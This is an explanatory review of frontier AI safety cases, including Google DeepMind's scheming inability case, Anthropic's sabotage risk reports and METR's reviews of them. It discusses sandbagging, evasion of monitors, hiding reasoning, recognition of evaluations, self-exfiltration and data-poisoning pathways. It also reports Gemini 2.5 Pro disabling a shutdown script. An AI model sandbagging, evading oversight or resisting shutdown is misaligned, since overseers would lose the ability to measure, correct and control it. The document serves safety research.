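Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies a similar process to a real model. To connect test scores with harm, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what every phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI might automate. This begins to build the kind of model nuclear engineers use to link core damage to deaths, though it depends on very few experts.

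Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google DeepMind's main cyber benchmark, but none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached an alert threshold, a sign that a dangerous level of capability may be near, but not the dangerous level itself. The first set of challenges can no longer support a claim of inability, so that claim now depends on the second. Before models solve the old tests, evaluation researchers have to keep producing harder ones that still resemble real attacks.

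### What a low score assumes

Balesni and colleagues set out the assumptions behind any inability argument that uses capability tests. Each assumption can be restated as something evaluation researchers would have to deliver.

| Assumption | What researchers must deliver | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The list of dangerous capabilities is complete | A way to search for routes to harm and to tell when the search can stop | No agreed procedure exists |
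| The tests cover the whole list | A test for each capability, or proof that failing one test predicts failing another | Skill at one task may not carry over to a related one |
| The tests resemble real use | Evidence that scores predict what the model does once deployed | Long tasks, and tasks involving people or large systems, are hard to imitate |
| Testers have brought out the model's full ability | An estimate of how much better anyone else could make it perform | Techniques improve quickly, and results depend on how much testers spend |
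| The model is not sandbagging | A check that would expose a capable model holding back | Prevention is an open research problem |

The third assumption is a problem even for well-funded tests. Google DeepMind describes model evaluations for biological and other weapons as highly uncertain proxies for harm, especially where an attacker needs practical laboratory skills, so it also considered early results from a trial. In that trial, novices did physical laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with only the internet. Such trials test the proxy directly, but this one used an older model than the company was about to release.

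Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability. When the attacker is sophisticated, Goemans and colleagues expect testers to give the model tools, build it into an agent, train it on relevant examples, and continue until further effort brings little improvement. A government might still have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on, so they propose setting the threshold conservatively.

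How large the safety margin should be depends on the gap between the testers' best result and what others could achieve. If testers reach 30% and the danger starts at 60%, a technique that doubled the score would use up the whole margin. Balesni and colleagues suggest extrapolating from past improvements in elicitation. Researchers could do this by retesting old models with new techniques and recording how much the scores rise. Without such figures, a developer can't say how large its margin should be. Elicitation is a weak point in practice too. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) says the company lacked high confidence in its elicitation of sabotage capabilities.

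A claim that a model "cannot" do something is also an implicit claim about its success rate. If a model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 3%. At that rate, 1,000 opportunities in deployment would produce about 30 successes. The number of test attempts should therefore depend on how many chances the model will get and whether a failed attempt would alert anyone.

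### Ruling out sandbagging

Balesni and colleagues propose three ways to argue that a model is not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on a test. The simplest is to show that the model can't sandbag because it can't reason about scheming at all. This argument doesn't work when the test measures an ability that sandbagging requires, because a model that hid its capacity for scheming would get the same low score as one that had none.

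Another option is to monitor the model for signs that it intends to underperform. Once the model can scheme without revealing it in reasoning we can read, this monitoring needs the interpretability tools that Apollo Research requires for later safety cases. An inability case can therefore need the same kind of detector as an alignment case.

The remaining option is to make sandbagging difficult. Testers can train the model on good solutions to half of the tasks, then test it on the other half. A model that has learned to do well on the first half should find it hard to feign incompetence on very similar tasks. This has its own assumptions:

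- The model can't resist the training.
- The solutions come from someone, or something, at least as capable as the model would be if it tried.
- The solutions suit the model's strengths. If they all solve physics problems by algebra and the model is much better at simulation, training could hide its real ability.

The method is also less certain to work on long tasks. A model that takes hundreds of steps soon reaches situations that none of the examples covered, and a very capable model might detect the difference and start sandbagging again.

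As a further check, developers can test a series of models at regular steps in general capability. If dangerous abilities rise steadily and then drop in a larger model, developers should investigate. But the check only works if abilities normally improve smoothly, and some may appear suddenly.

Neither Goemans and colleagues nor Balesni and colleagues say how much hidden ability an anti-sandbagging method must recover. Researchers could measure this on model organisms trained to sandbag, whose true scores they know. If the method recovered only half of the true score, a developer would have to allow for true scores up to twice as high as the measured ones, and possibly higher for a model that had learned to sandbag on its own.

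In a worked example, Balesni and colleagues imagine an AI agent for which inability arguments fail even though testers do everything right. The agent can do six to eight hours of a research engineer's work and prepares training data for other models. It does well on most tests of visible scheming, so its developers can't argue that it is unable to scheme. They also can't argue that it is harmless, because it succeeds about half the time when they simulate the deployment and instruct it to corrupt the data. They have to rely on control measures instead. The results are invented, but Balesni and colleagues expected frontier developers to have such agents by early 2026.

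### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025 a team led by Mary Phuong at Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming, with evidence from real models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praise the case for being unusually clear about its structure, its dependence on evaluations and some of its weaknesses.

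The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of them.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is knowledge of oneself and one's circumstances, and the ability to use it. The case considers three main routes to harm, through sabotage of code, research and people's decisions.

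The first premise relies on a comparison with employees. Companies already check their staff's work, and according to the case, this oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from doing severe damage. A model under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as those people to do the same.

Five stealth evaluations and eleven situational awareness evaluations provide evidence for the second premise. The stealth evaluations test a model's ability to cover up sabotage, evade a monitor, break rules strategically over a long task, act under partial oversight and influence a person's decision. Most of the situational awareness evaluations test whether a model working as an agent notices that something about its own set-up is keeping it from finishing a task.

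The second premise seems to provide some protection against error, because the developer can be wrong about one ability and still be right about the other. This protection is much weaker if both judgements can fail for the same reason. For example, a model that sandbagged could invalidate both sets of tests at once. There is also no protection if the first premise is false, since a model might then cause harm with only one of the abilities, or neither.

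### Does severe harm require stealth?

The review team's six members each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield developed with Rushby. It aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the case's conclusion. Reviewers check the logic of each step, look for defeaters, weigh the evidence and write opposing arguments. The team tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract the bias of people defending their own case.

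Their most direct argument against the first premise uses two accidents in which people working under ordinary oversight caused great damage without hiding anything. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

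CrowdStrike is a better counter-example than Knight Capital. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Google DeepMind's definition, incidents that "significantly harm humanity", is vaguer and might exclude both. Neither company was dealing with a saboteur. Still, if a careless change can get past the normal checks, a malicious one that looks equally ordinary probably can too. The saboteur would only need to avoid suspicion until the change took effect.

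The reviewers found little evidence for the case's claim about human oversight. The case cites "threat modelling and examples", but they found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. AI systems can work faster than employees, produce more than anyone can review, and repeat the same mistake across many copies. Google DeepMind's team had acknowledged several of these differences but not resolved them.

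The premise about situational awareness has a similar gap. The reviewers accept that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but the sources cited for the case don't establish how much. A developer might also give a model the missing awareness by accident, since the model can read about its surroundings in instructions, stored notes and company documents without having to work them out. The tests mostly cover the model alone, whereas the reviewers list 11 components of a realistic deployment, including memory, tools, monitors and the people in charge.

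Some routes to harm need neither ability. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent access to important systems, the agent proposes a change that passes automated checks, and a colleague approves it without noticing the risk. The change causes a widespread outage at Google Cloud. The agent isn't scheming, so the scenario doesn't contradict a safety case limited to scheming. But the top-level claim in the published diagram, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, is much broader than the argument in the text.

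Better stealth tests therefore can't repair the case on their own. Someone first has to establish how much stealth a model would need in a specific deployment, for example by having red teams try to get harmful changes past the actual reviewers and monitors. That experiment would measure oversight as well as ability, and the argument would start to resemble a control case.

### Three tests of the evidence

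The reviewers then asked how much the evaluation results support the second premise. They judged the evidence in three ways:

- **Proxy validity:** do the tasks measure the ability in question?
- **Benchmark performance:** do the results reliably show that the model does badly on those tasks?
- **Transfer:** does doing badly on the tasks mean that the model lacks the ability in real use?

For each claim, they considered whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A formal version would calculate a likelihood ratio:

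P(the model fails the tests | it lacks the ability) ÷ P(the model fails the tests | it has the ability)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without the ability fails the evaluation 95% of the time and a model with it fails 5% of the time. Failure is then 19 times as likely for an incapable model as for a capable one, so someone who was 50% sure that a model was incapable should be 95% sure after seeing it fail. If half of capable models would also fail, because they sandbag or because the tasks miss the form of the ability that matters, the ratio falls to 1.9 and the same person should be only about 66% sure.

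The reviewers gave verbal ratings instead of publishing numbers like these, because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence too closely related.

| Test of the evidence | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Benchmark performance | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| Transfer | Weak support | Weak support |

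The stealth ratings depend mainly on two of the five evaluations, which test covering up sabotage and evading a monitor. A model with excellent stealth should have done better on both than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The long rule-breaking task is less informative because a model could fail it through poor planning. The reviewers thought the other two evaluations measured stealth poorly and counted the results as weak evidence against the inability claim.

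Nine of the eleven awareness evaluations follow the same pattern, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. All eleven require the model to act, so a model that understands its situation could still fail because it gives up early, uses its tools badly, or chooses not to act. Most last a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over weeks through stored notes.

"Basic situational awareness" also lacks a precise definition, so it is hard to say whether three kinds of test are enough. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a review of 445 AI evaluations, which found that papers often fail to define their concepts and claim more than their evidence supports.

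The reviewers' ratings are also judgements, and the reviewers found the exercise more useful for making them examine the evidence than for its results. But the gap between the second and third rows doesn't depend on the exact ratings. Repeating the same tasks would improve only the evidence on benchmark performance. To improve the evidence on transfer, researchers would have to test the whole deployed system on varied tasks and show that the scores predict something observable in real use.

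### Three counter-cases

The team also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The team does not claim in them that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm.

The reviewers' first criticism concerns the evaluations. Besides the problems with coverage and independence, the case lists sandbagging as a limitation but does nothing to rule it out, and it doesn't use interpretability to look for abilities the model didn't display. The reviewers also doubt that behavioural tests could ever be enough for a high-stakes decision. Safety-critical industries often require a probability of failure of around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. AI developers might reasonably accept a less demanding target, but they would have to state it before anyone could work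 out how many tests they needed.

The second counter-case is about human oversight. The published argument doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or what they can shut down. Reviewers get tired, come to trust a system that is usually right, and work under time pressure. If AI systems also help write the monitors and tests used to oversee later models, a misaligned model could weaken the checks on its successors.

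In the third, the reviewers object to relying only on tests of the finished product. In aviation and nuclear power, developers must also show that they have a sound process for finding hazards, making changes and responding to problems. Such evidence would give some assurance that the developer will notice when the inability claim stops being true, though it can't show what a model is able to do. The Gemini case covers immediate successors for about four months, while the company works to improve planning and other useful skills that also make a model better at stealth.

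### Research exercise or deployment decision?

Barrett and colleagues applied the standards they would expect for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case for one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case. But the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its capability levels for misalignment exploratory and illustrative, and sets no explicit risk acceptance criteria for them. The report on Gemini 3 Pro describes the stealth and awareness tests in much the same way.

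If the case was a research exercise, some of the criticism is too harsh, since a paper introducing new evaluations doesn't need a full hazard analysis or a plan for maintaining the case over a product's lifetime. The objections about accidents, overlapping tests and sandbagging still apply, because they concern whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Barrett and colleagues themselves say the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing specific to Google DeepMind.

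The exchange between the two sides was short. Phuong clarified the meaning of the top-level claim before the review began, and Google DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. A longer exchange might have easily settled some points, such as whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

### Newer models

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. The model still failed most of the tests, as the inability argument requires. The reviewers' doubts about transfer also apply to these scores.

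Less detail is available about the next model in the series, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's February model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), describes it as the company's most advanced model at the time. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in the areas of AI research and misalignment but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the relevant capability levels. It didn't publish the detailed results.

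Showing that a model can't reliably succeed at sabotage is less reassuring than showing that it can't succeed at all. Suppose a model succeeds in one sabotage attempt out of ten and gets caught in the other nine. Its developers would probably catch the first attempt, but that attempt would still have a 10% chance of succeeding. If failed attempts went unnoticed, the model could keep trying. A developer using this argument would have to publish the success rate and show that its monitoring catches the failures.

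Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, adds a formal capability level for stealth and situational awareness, to cover models for which the inability argument fails. The company will treat a model below all its capability levels as an acceptable risk. It can still deploy a model that reaches the new level if it decides that safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

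The second of those options requires a different kind of evaluation. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gram, an automated system that places Gemini models in simulated coding and research jobs to see whether the models choose to sabotage the work. Such tests don't have to establish the limit of a model's ability, but they reintroduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested.

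<!-- Note for the editor, not part of the section: the researcher's notes say the tool refused the Phuong et al. paper as "not to be used" under any address, and ask you to confirm its use. I saw no confirmation, so I took nothing from S2 or S7. The section therefore leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, the pass rule and the paper's own robustness checks; its account of the case comes from the outside review and Google DeepMind's other documents. If you approve the paper, these belong under "Google DeepMind's scheming case". -->

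## What did Anthropic learn from writing a case for a deployed model?

Google DeepMind's inability case depended on what a model could not do, but Anthropic planned a broader argument for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. In a pilot report published that October, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. It gave no probability because it did not think anyone understood the routes to harm well enough to agree on one. No release decision depended on the pilot, since Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a document for Opus 4.

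Anthropic called the document a risk report rather than a safety case for two reasons. Bowman, who helped write the report, said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), that a safety case in older industries implies rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics, and that AI safety has nothing comparable. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the other reason in a post announcing the report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They were only describing the risk as they saw it, and did not want to imply that they had shown it to be below a level set in advance. The second reason matters more for success criteria, because evidence can't fall short of a level unless someone sets one in advance.

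### Why three separate arguments did not work

Bowman's team had planned three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would catch an attempt in time. If the arguments' errors were independent, all three would rarely be wrong at once.

The capability argument was already dubious because, Bowman said, current models can do "a lot of quite scary things" when nobody is monitoring them or trying to stop them. The alignment argument almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out that an unusual context in a single conversation would push a model out of its normal persona and give it a chance to do damage. For control, the team knew what it would need to build, but no frontier developer had all of the infrastructure, and difficult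 trade-offs involving privacy and response times remained.

The team instead listed nine pathways to catastrophe and made a few dozen small claims about the model and the company. It then wrote a couple of pages on each pathway, explaining how those claims together supported the conclusion that the risk was low. The table gives Anthropic's judgement of what each pathway would require of the model and how strongly two kinds of evidence counted against that pathway.

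| Pathway | Frequency of bad actions needed | Complexity | Lack of bad intentions | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting security holes for later models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
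| Leaking the company's secrets | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself to an outside server | Low | High | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unmonitored inside the company | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

Evidence about capability is most useful for assessing complex plans, because they give an unreliable model many chances to make a visible mistake. Evidence about alignment is most useful for assessing plans that require bad actions in many unrelated conversations, because a model would need a stable goal to carry them out. Monitoring then only has to catch clumsy or frequent attempts.

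Leaking secrets requires neither skill nor persistence. Anthropic judged this the pathway that it was least able to rule out, though also the furthest from direct catastrophic harm. In a small test with 11 scenarios, Opus 4 found documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. Each scenario was run ten times, and the model leaked nothing. If all 110 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate would be 2.7%. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, there were only 11 independent tests, and the bound is 24%. Few real sessions would contain such documents, but even a few leaks could do a lot of damage.

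The new structure also loses the protection of independent arguments. Anthropic trusts its simple monitoring and its alignment tests partly because it thinks Opus 4 is not skilled enough to fool them, so a mistake about capability would weaken all three kinds of evidence at once.

### What the evidence consisted of

Anthropic's case relied mostly on evaluations. Its alignment audit used well over a dozen behavioural evaluations and red-teaming techniques, plus hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model. Three further tests measured whether Opus 4 could sabotage a task without getting caught. In one, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task while doing an ordinary job. When Opus 4 could reason in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic was unsure whether these tests had drawn out the model's full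 abilities, and part of the case rested instead on Opus 4's similarity to earlier models that had caused no such trouble.

Anthropic did not use interpretability tools, which read the model's internals, "in any significant way", though it expected them to give firmer assurance in future that a model was not deliberately undermining its evaluations. If it had not already deployed similar models, it would have hoped to rely more on evidence from Opus 4's internals that the model was not sandbagging. It also expected progress in comparing the internals of two models to make it harder for a model to poison its successor's training data undetected, but considered this only weakly reassuring.

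The work took about six months and produced a 60-page document. According to Bowman, most of the time went on finding out who would see it if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. This meant talking to hundreds of people. Before the report was final, Anthropic had released two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the argument did not cover. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both were more likely to recognise that they were being evaluated. An interpretability method that takes months to apply to a new model would have the same problem.

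### What it did for research priorities

Bowman says the exercise was a great source of plans for new safeguards and gives two examples. The team realised that an interpretability method it had not prioritised could make part of the case much stronger. It also found that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered to two or three of the pathways. Bowman does not name the method or say which part of the case it would help, so other interpretability researchers can't use that example to decide what to work on or how good their results must be. It does support the claim that writing a case can change researchers' priorities.

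Of the ten possible improvements Anthropic listed, five would extend monitoring, code review or audits, four would improve evaluations, and one would change the model's training. Only one mentions the model's internals, as a possible way to adjust how cautious a model is during sabotage tests. Anthropic guessed that a monitor covering most internal use could cut the risk more than tenfold if it could also stop the model, and that monitoring tools for experimental agents might halve the risk.

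These priorities differ from those in Anthropic's 2024 sketch, which called for features that reveal harmful intent and a way to change what a model believes about a test. Bowman says that working with real models changed the team's focus dramatically, and that the earlier hypothetical exercises were more speculative. But the sketch concerned a model that might be able to spoil its own evaluations, and Anthropic thought Opus 4 could not do so reliably. Cheap monitoring is a sensible priority for such a model, though the sketch may still be right about more capable ones. Anthropic expected near-future models to be able to subvert many of the methods it had used.

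The most useful part of the report for other researchers may be a list of findings that would call its argument into question. They include:

- A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 did on any of the sabotage tests, and the improvement seems genuine.
- A study with model organisms shows that a model no more capable than Opus 4 can get past every audit method and still carry out one of the pathways.
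- Anthropic deploys a model where a pathway clearly applies and fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing.
- Anthropic trains a new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning, measured in episodes.

These are criteria for failure rather than success, but they are specific enough to check. An outside team could attempt the experiments described in the first two on a model it can access. Anthropic does not explain why it set the limits at a half, 25 and five. The fact that nobody has broken the audit is reassuring only if capable people have tried.

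### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of the report and agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, but had three significant objections (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

The first was to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that concealing a bad goal might not be a complex task, because a model could learn in training not to write about such goals and would then show few signs of them. The second was that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise evaluations without any written reasoning. It had visibly noticed that it was being tested in about 5% of the automated audit conversations, but that figure excludes any times it noticed without writing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found unexpressed awareness of this kind in Opus 4.6 by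 reading its internal activity, so interpretability could help to fill this gap.

METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of some pathways, mainly sabotaging safety experiments and poisoning training data. Much of the argument depends on those judgements, because the model's unreliability would be much less reassuring if poisoning the data were easy.

METR had a lesser objection about the audit's track record. Anthropic pointed out that its methods had caught the planted flaw in both of its model organism exercises. METR replied that both used a model trained on the invented documents about reward-model biases, and that the behaviour was so broad and easy to trigger that it was unsurprising auditors noticed it. The exercises therefore provided little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated misalignment. METR recommended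 testing the company's monitors against model organisms or known incidents too, and wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical so that readers would know which results could change the conclusion.

The review led to the best-documented change in practice. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible and could have taught the model to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic revised the report, blamed internal miscommunication, and said that METR's questions had helped speed up changes to how it trains newer models. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can look effective only because the model has learned not to write such thoughts down, and outside researchers could not have discovered this problem from the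 monitor's results alone.

### The reports of 2026

Anthropic published a second sabotage report in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) judged that the model was still below the capability threshold at which its policy required a full argument about misalignment. But it said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and more subjective, so it wrote the report anyway. The report lists eight pathways instead of nine and no longer treats leaks as a separate one.

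The argument had also shifted towards alignment. The first two of the three main claims about Opus 4 concerned its limited abilities. The new report makes four general claims, as summarised by METR (2026). The first is that any model trained under Anthropic's current practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals, and the second is that an alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals. That assessment drew on interpretability, simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. Interpretability, which had played no significant part in the earlier argument, was now one of several sources of evidence for one claim. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the tools would have found a dangerous goal if there had been one.

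Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a section on contamination and "Goodharting", which happens when optimising a measure stops it from tracking what it stands for. Training can make this form of the proxy problem worse. The update also treats opaque reasoning and secret keeping as capabilities relevant to the risk, which fits METR's concern about what a model can do without writing it down.

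METR was less satisfied with the argument in Anthropic's first general Risk Report, from February 2026, that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

The next Risk Report, a 186-page document published in August, covered an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic became less confident about automated research because its most concrete evaluations had begun to "saturate", in the words of a news story carried by Webull, meaning they no longer detected improvements in the models.

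Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low. In its later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, the company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations. It did not credit a planned alignment test or an interpretability tool. Anthropic used a risk report to publish bad news about itself, which counts in favour of such reports, but the change casts some doubt on the evidence behind the earlier "very low" ratings.

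### From an affirmative case to a risk report

The pilot was practice for a requirement that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained until February 2026. Once a model passed a certain threshold for doing AI research, the company had to write an "affirmative case", much like a safety case, that identified the main risks from misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

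Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that requirement with a recommendation that the whole industry make a strong argument against sabotage, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which are "not hard commitments".

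Anthropic's main reason is that a careful developer who pauses while others continue could leave the world less safe. It also found its own thresholds hard to apply. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. However, passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

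The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. The old policy did commit Anthropic to reducing risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, though it had some of the same weakness, because it didn't define "acceptable" with a number and Anthropic judged its own case.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps part of that commitment. The company will delay development if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over its competitors and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The policy requires external review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, asks for it.

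OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted broadly similar frameworks, and rules in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Google, Meta and OpenAI also joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents inside the companies, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes.

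### Is there a target for interpretability?

In the policy, Anthropic plans to carry out alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" for models that can automate research. This wording did not change between versions 3.0 and 3.4. On misalignment, Anthropic recommends that the rest of the industry provide evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage, but it does not say that any of this evidence should come from interpretability.

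The roadmap's October target for alignment assessments went further. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company would aim for interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could do this, but high confidence in the rest of the goal. One worry was that applying interpretability to a new frontier model might take too long to finish before release.

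It is hard to see how Anthropic could have clearly failed this target. It only had to "aim" for a signal, did not say how large a signal would be meaningful, and assessed its own work. Not using interpretability at all would have been a clear failure, but people could have disagreed about whether a weak result was one.

Another goal in the same roadmap was firmer, because a test could show that Anthropic had missed it. Anthropic wanted an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It compared the two on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The internal method beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other.

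A similar test for interpretability would give auditors the same model organisms with and without the tools, and set in advance how many more flaws they must find with the tools. Even this test might be too easy to pass, since an auditor with a natural language autoencoder did much better than one without it but still failed most of the time.

On October 19, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about each model, included interpretability evidence. This shows that the company used the tools, but not how much they added to behavioural tests. Anthropic also said it had tested its alignment arguments on model organisms less extensively than it had intended. Its current roadmap has no replacement goal for alignment, and the company says it is still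 considering which goals would be most effective.

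## What other standards could judge this research, and what speaks against safety cases?

Researchers who don't start from a safety case still need a way to tell whether their work is succeeding. Since December 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and a group of mostly academic researchers have each described a standard for this. All three standards are easier to apply today than the requirements in the published safety case sketches, partly because they are less demanding.

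### Proxy tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that matters directly for making advanced AI go well. It then picks a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. To check the choice, the researchers ask whether success at the task would make them believe they were closer to the goal.

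Their main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Existing alignment tests found 0% misalignment, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered the model away from recognising the tests, the measured rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post, Nanda stressed that comparing the model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts was enough, and that the field's work towards near-complete understanding had not helped at all.

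The best argument for proxy tasks is the Google DeepMind team's experience with SAEs. The team spent the first half of 2024 improving reconstruction scores and learned little about what SAEs were good for. It learned much more once it used them for tasks such as recognising harmful requests. SAEs did worse than simpler methods when the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, but they were good for finding explanations that nobody had thought of. The team didn't need a safety case to decide to cut back its SAE research.

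A proxy task can also mislead. For example, a lie detector might do well on the task by catching only models that write out their intention to lie. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to keep asking how doing well on the task could differ from achieving the goal, to test on different data, and to change the task if it stops being a good measure of the goal. These checks rely on the researchers' own judgement, whereas a safety case states the link between test and goal in writing, so outsiders can challenge it.

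Proxy tasks are also better at ranking methods than at showing that any method is good enough. The steering only partly suppressed Sonnet's awareness of being tested, so the true rate of misalignment might have been higher than 8%, or the steering might have caused some of the bad behaviour. The result was a great improvement for auditors who had seen a rate of 0%, but a developer who had to show that the rate was below 1% would still have no usable figure.

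The two standards could also lead researchers to build different numbers of model organisms. Nanda and colleagues think model organisms are highly artificial and may have quirks that real models don't share, so they want projects that use them to have an especially convincing goal and task. A team following that advice might build only a few model organisms, while a safety case could need hundreds.

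A project can succeed under this standard without using interpretability. The Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. The team reached a good explanation of one alarming behaviour using the available method that required the least effort.

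### Results that people can act on

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a result by the decisions it leads to outside interpretability research, counting only decisions that people would not have made otherwise. It grades work on how precisely the work specifies an action and how well experiments support that action. Its checklist covers whether a method beats ordinary baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, works across different settings, and changes its target without damaging other abilities.

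They argue that the field lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods. Journals and conferences accept papers just for presenting a new technique and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough.

Some research meets this standard but would have no place in a safety case. A radiologist needs to know whether an AI-assisted diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, but no developer decides whether to release a model on that basis. One project that Orgad and colleagues cite was clearly a success, though it did not make a dangerous model safer. The researchers estimated which training examples were harming a robot's performance, and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data.

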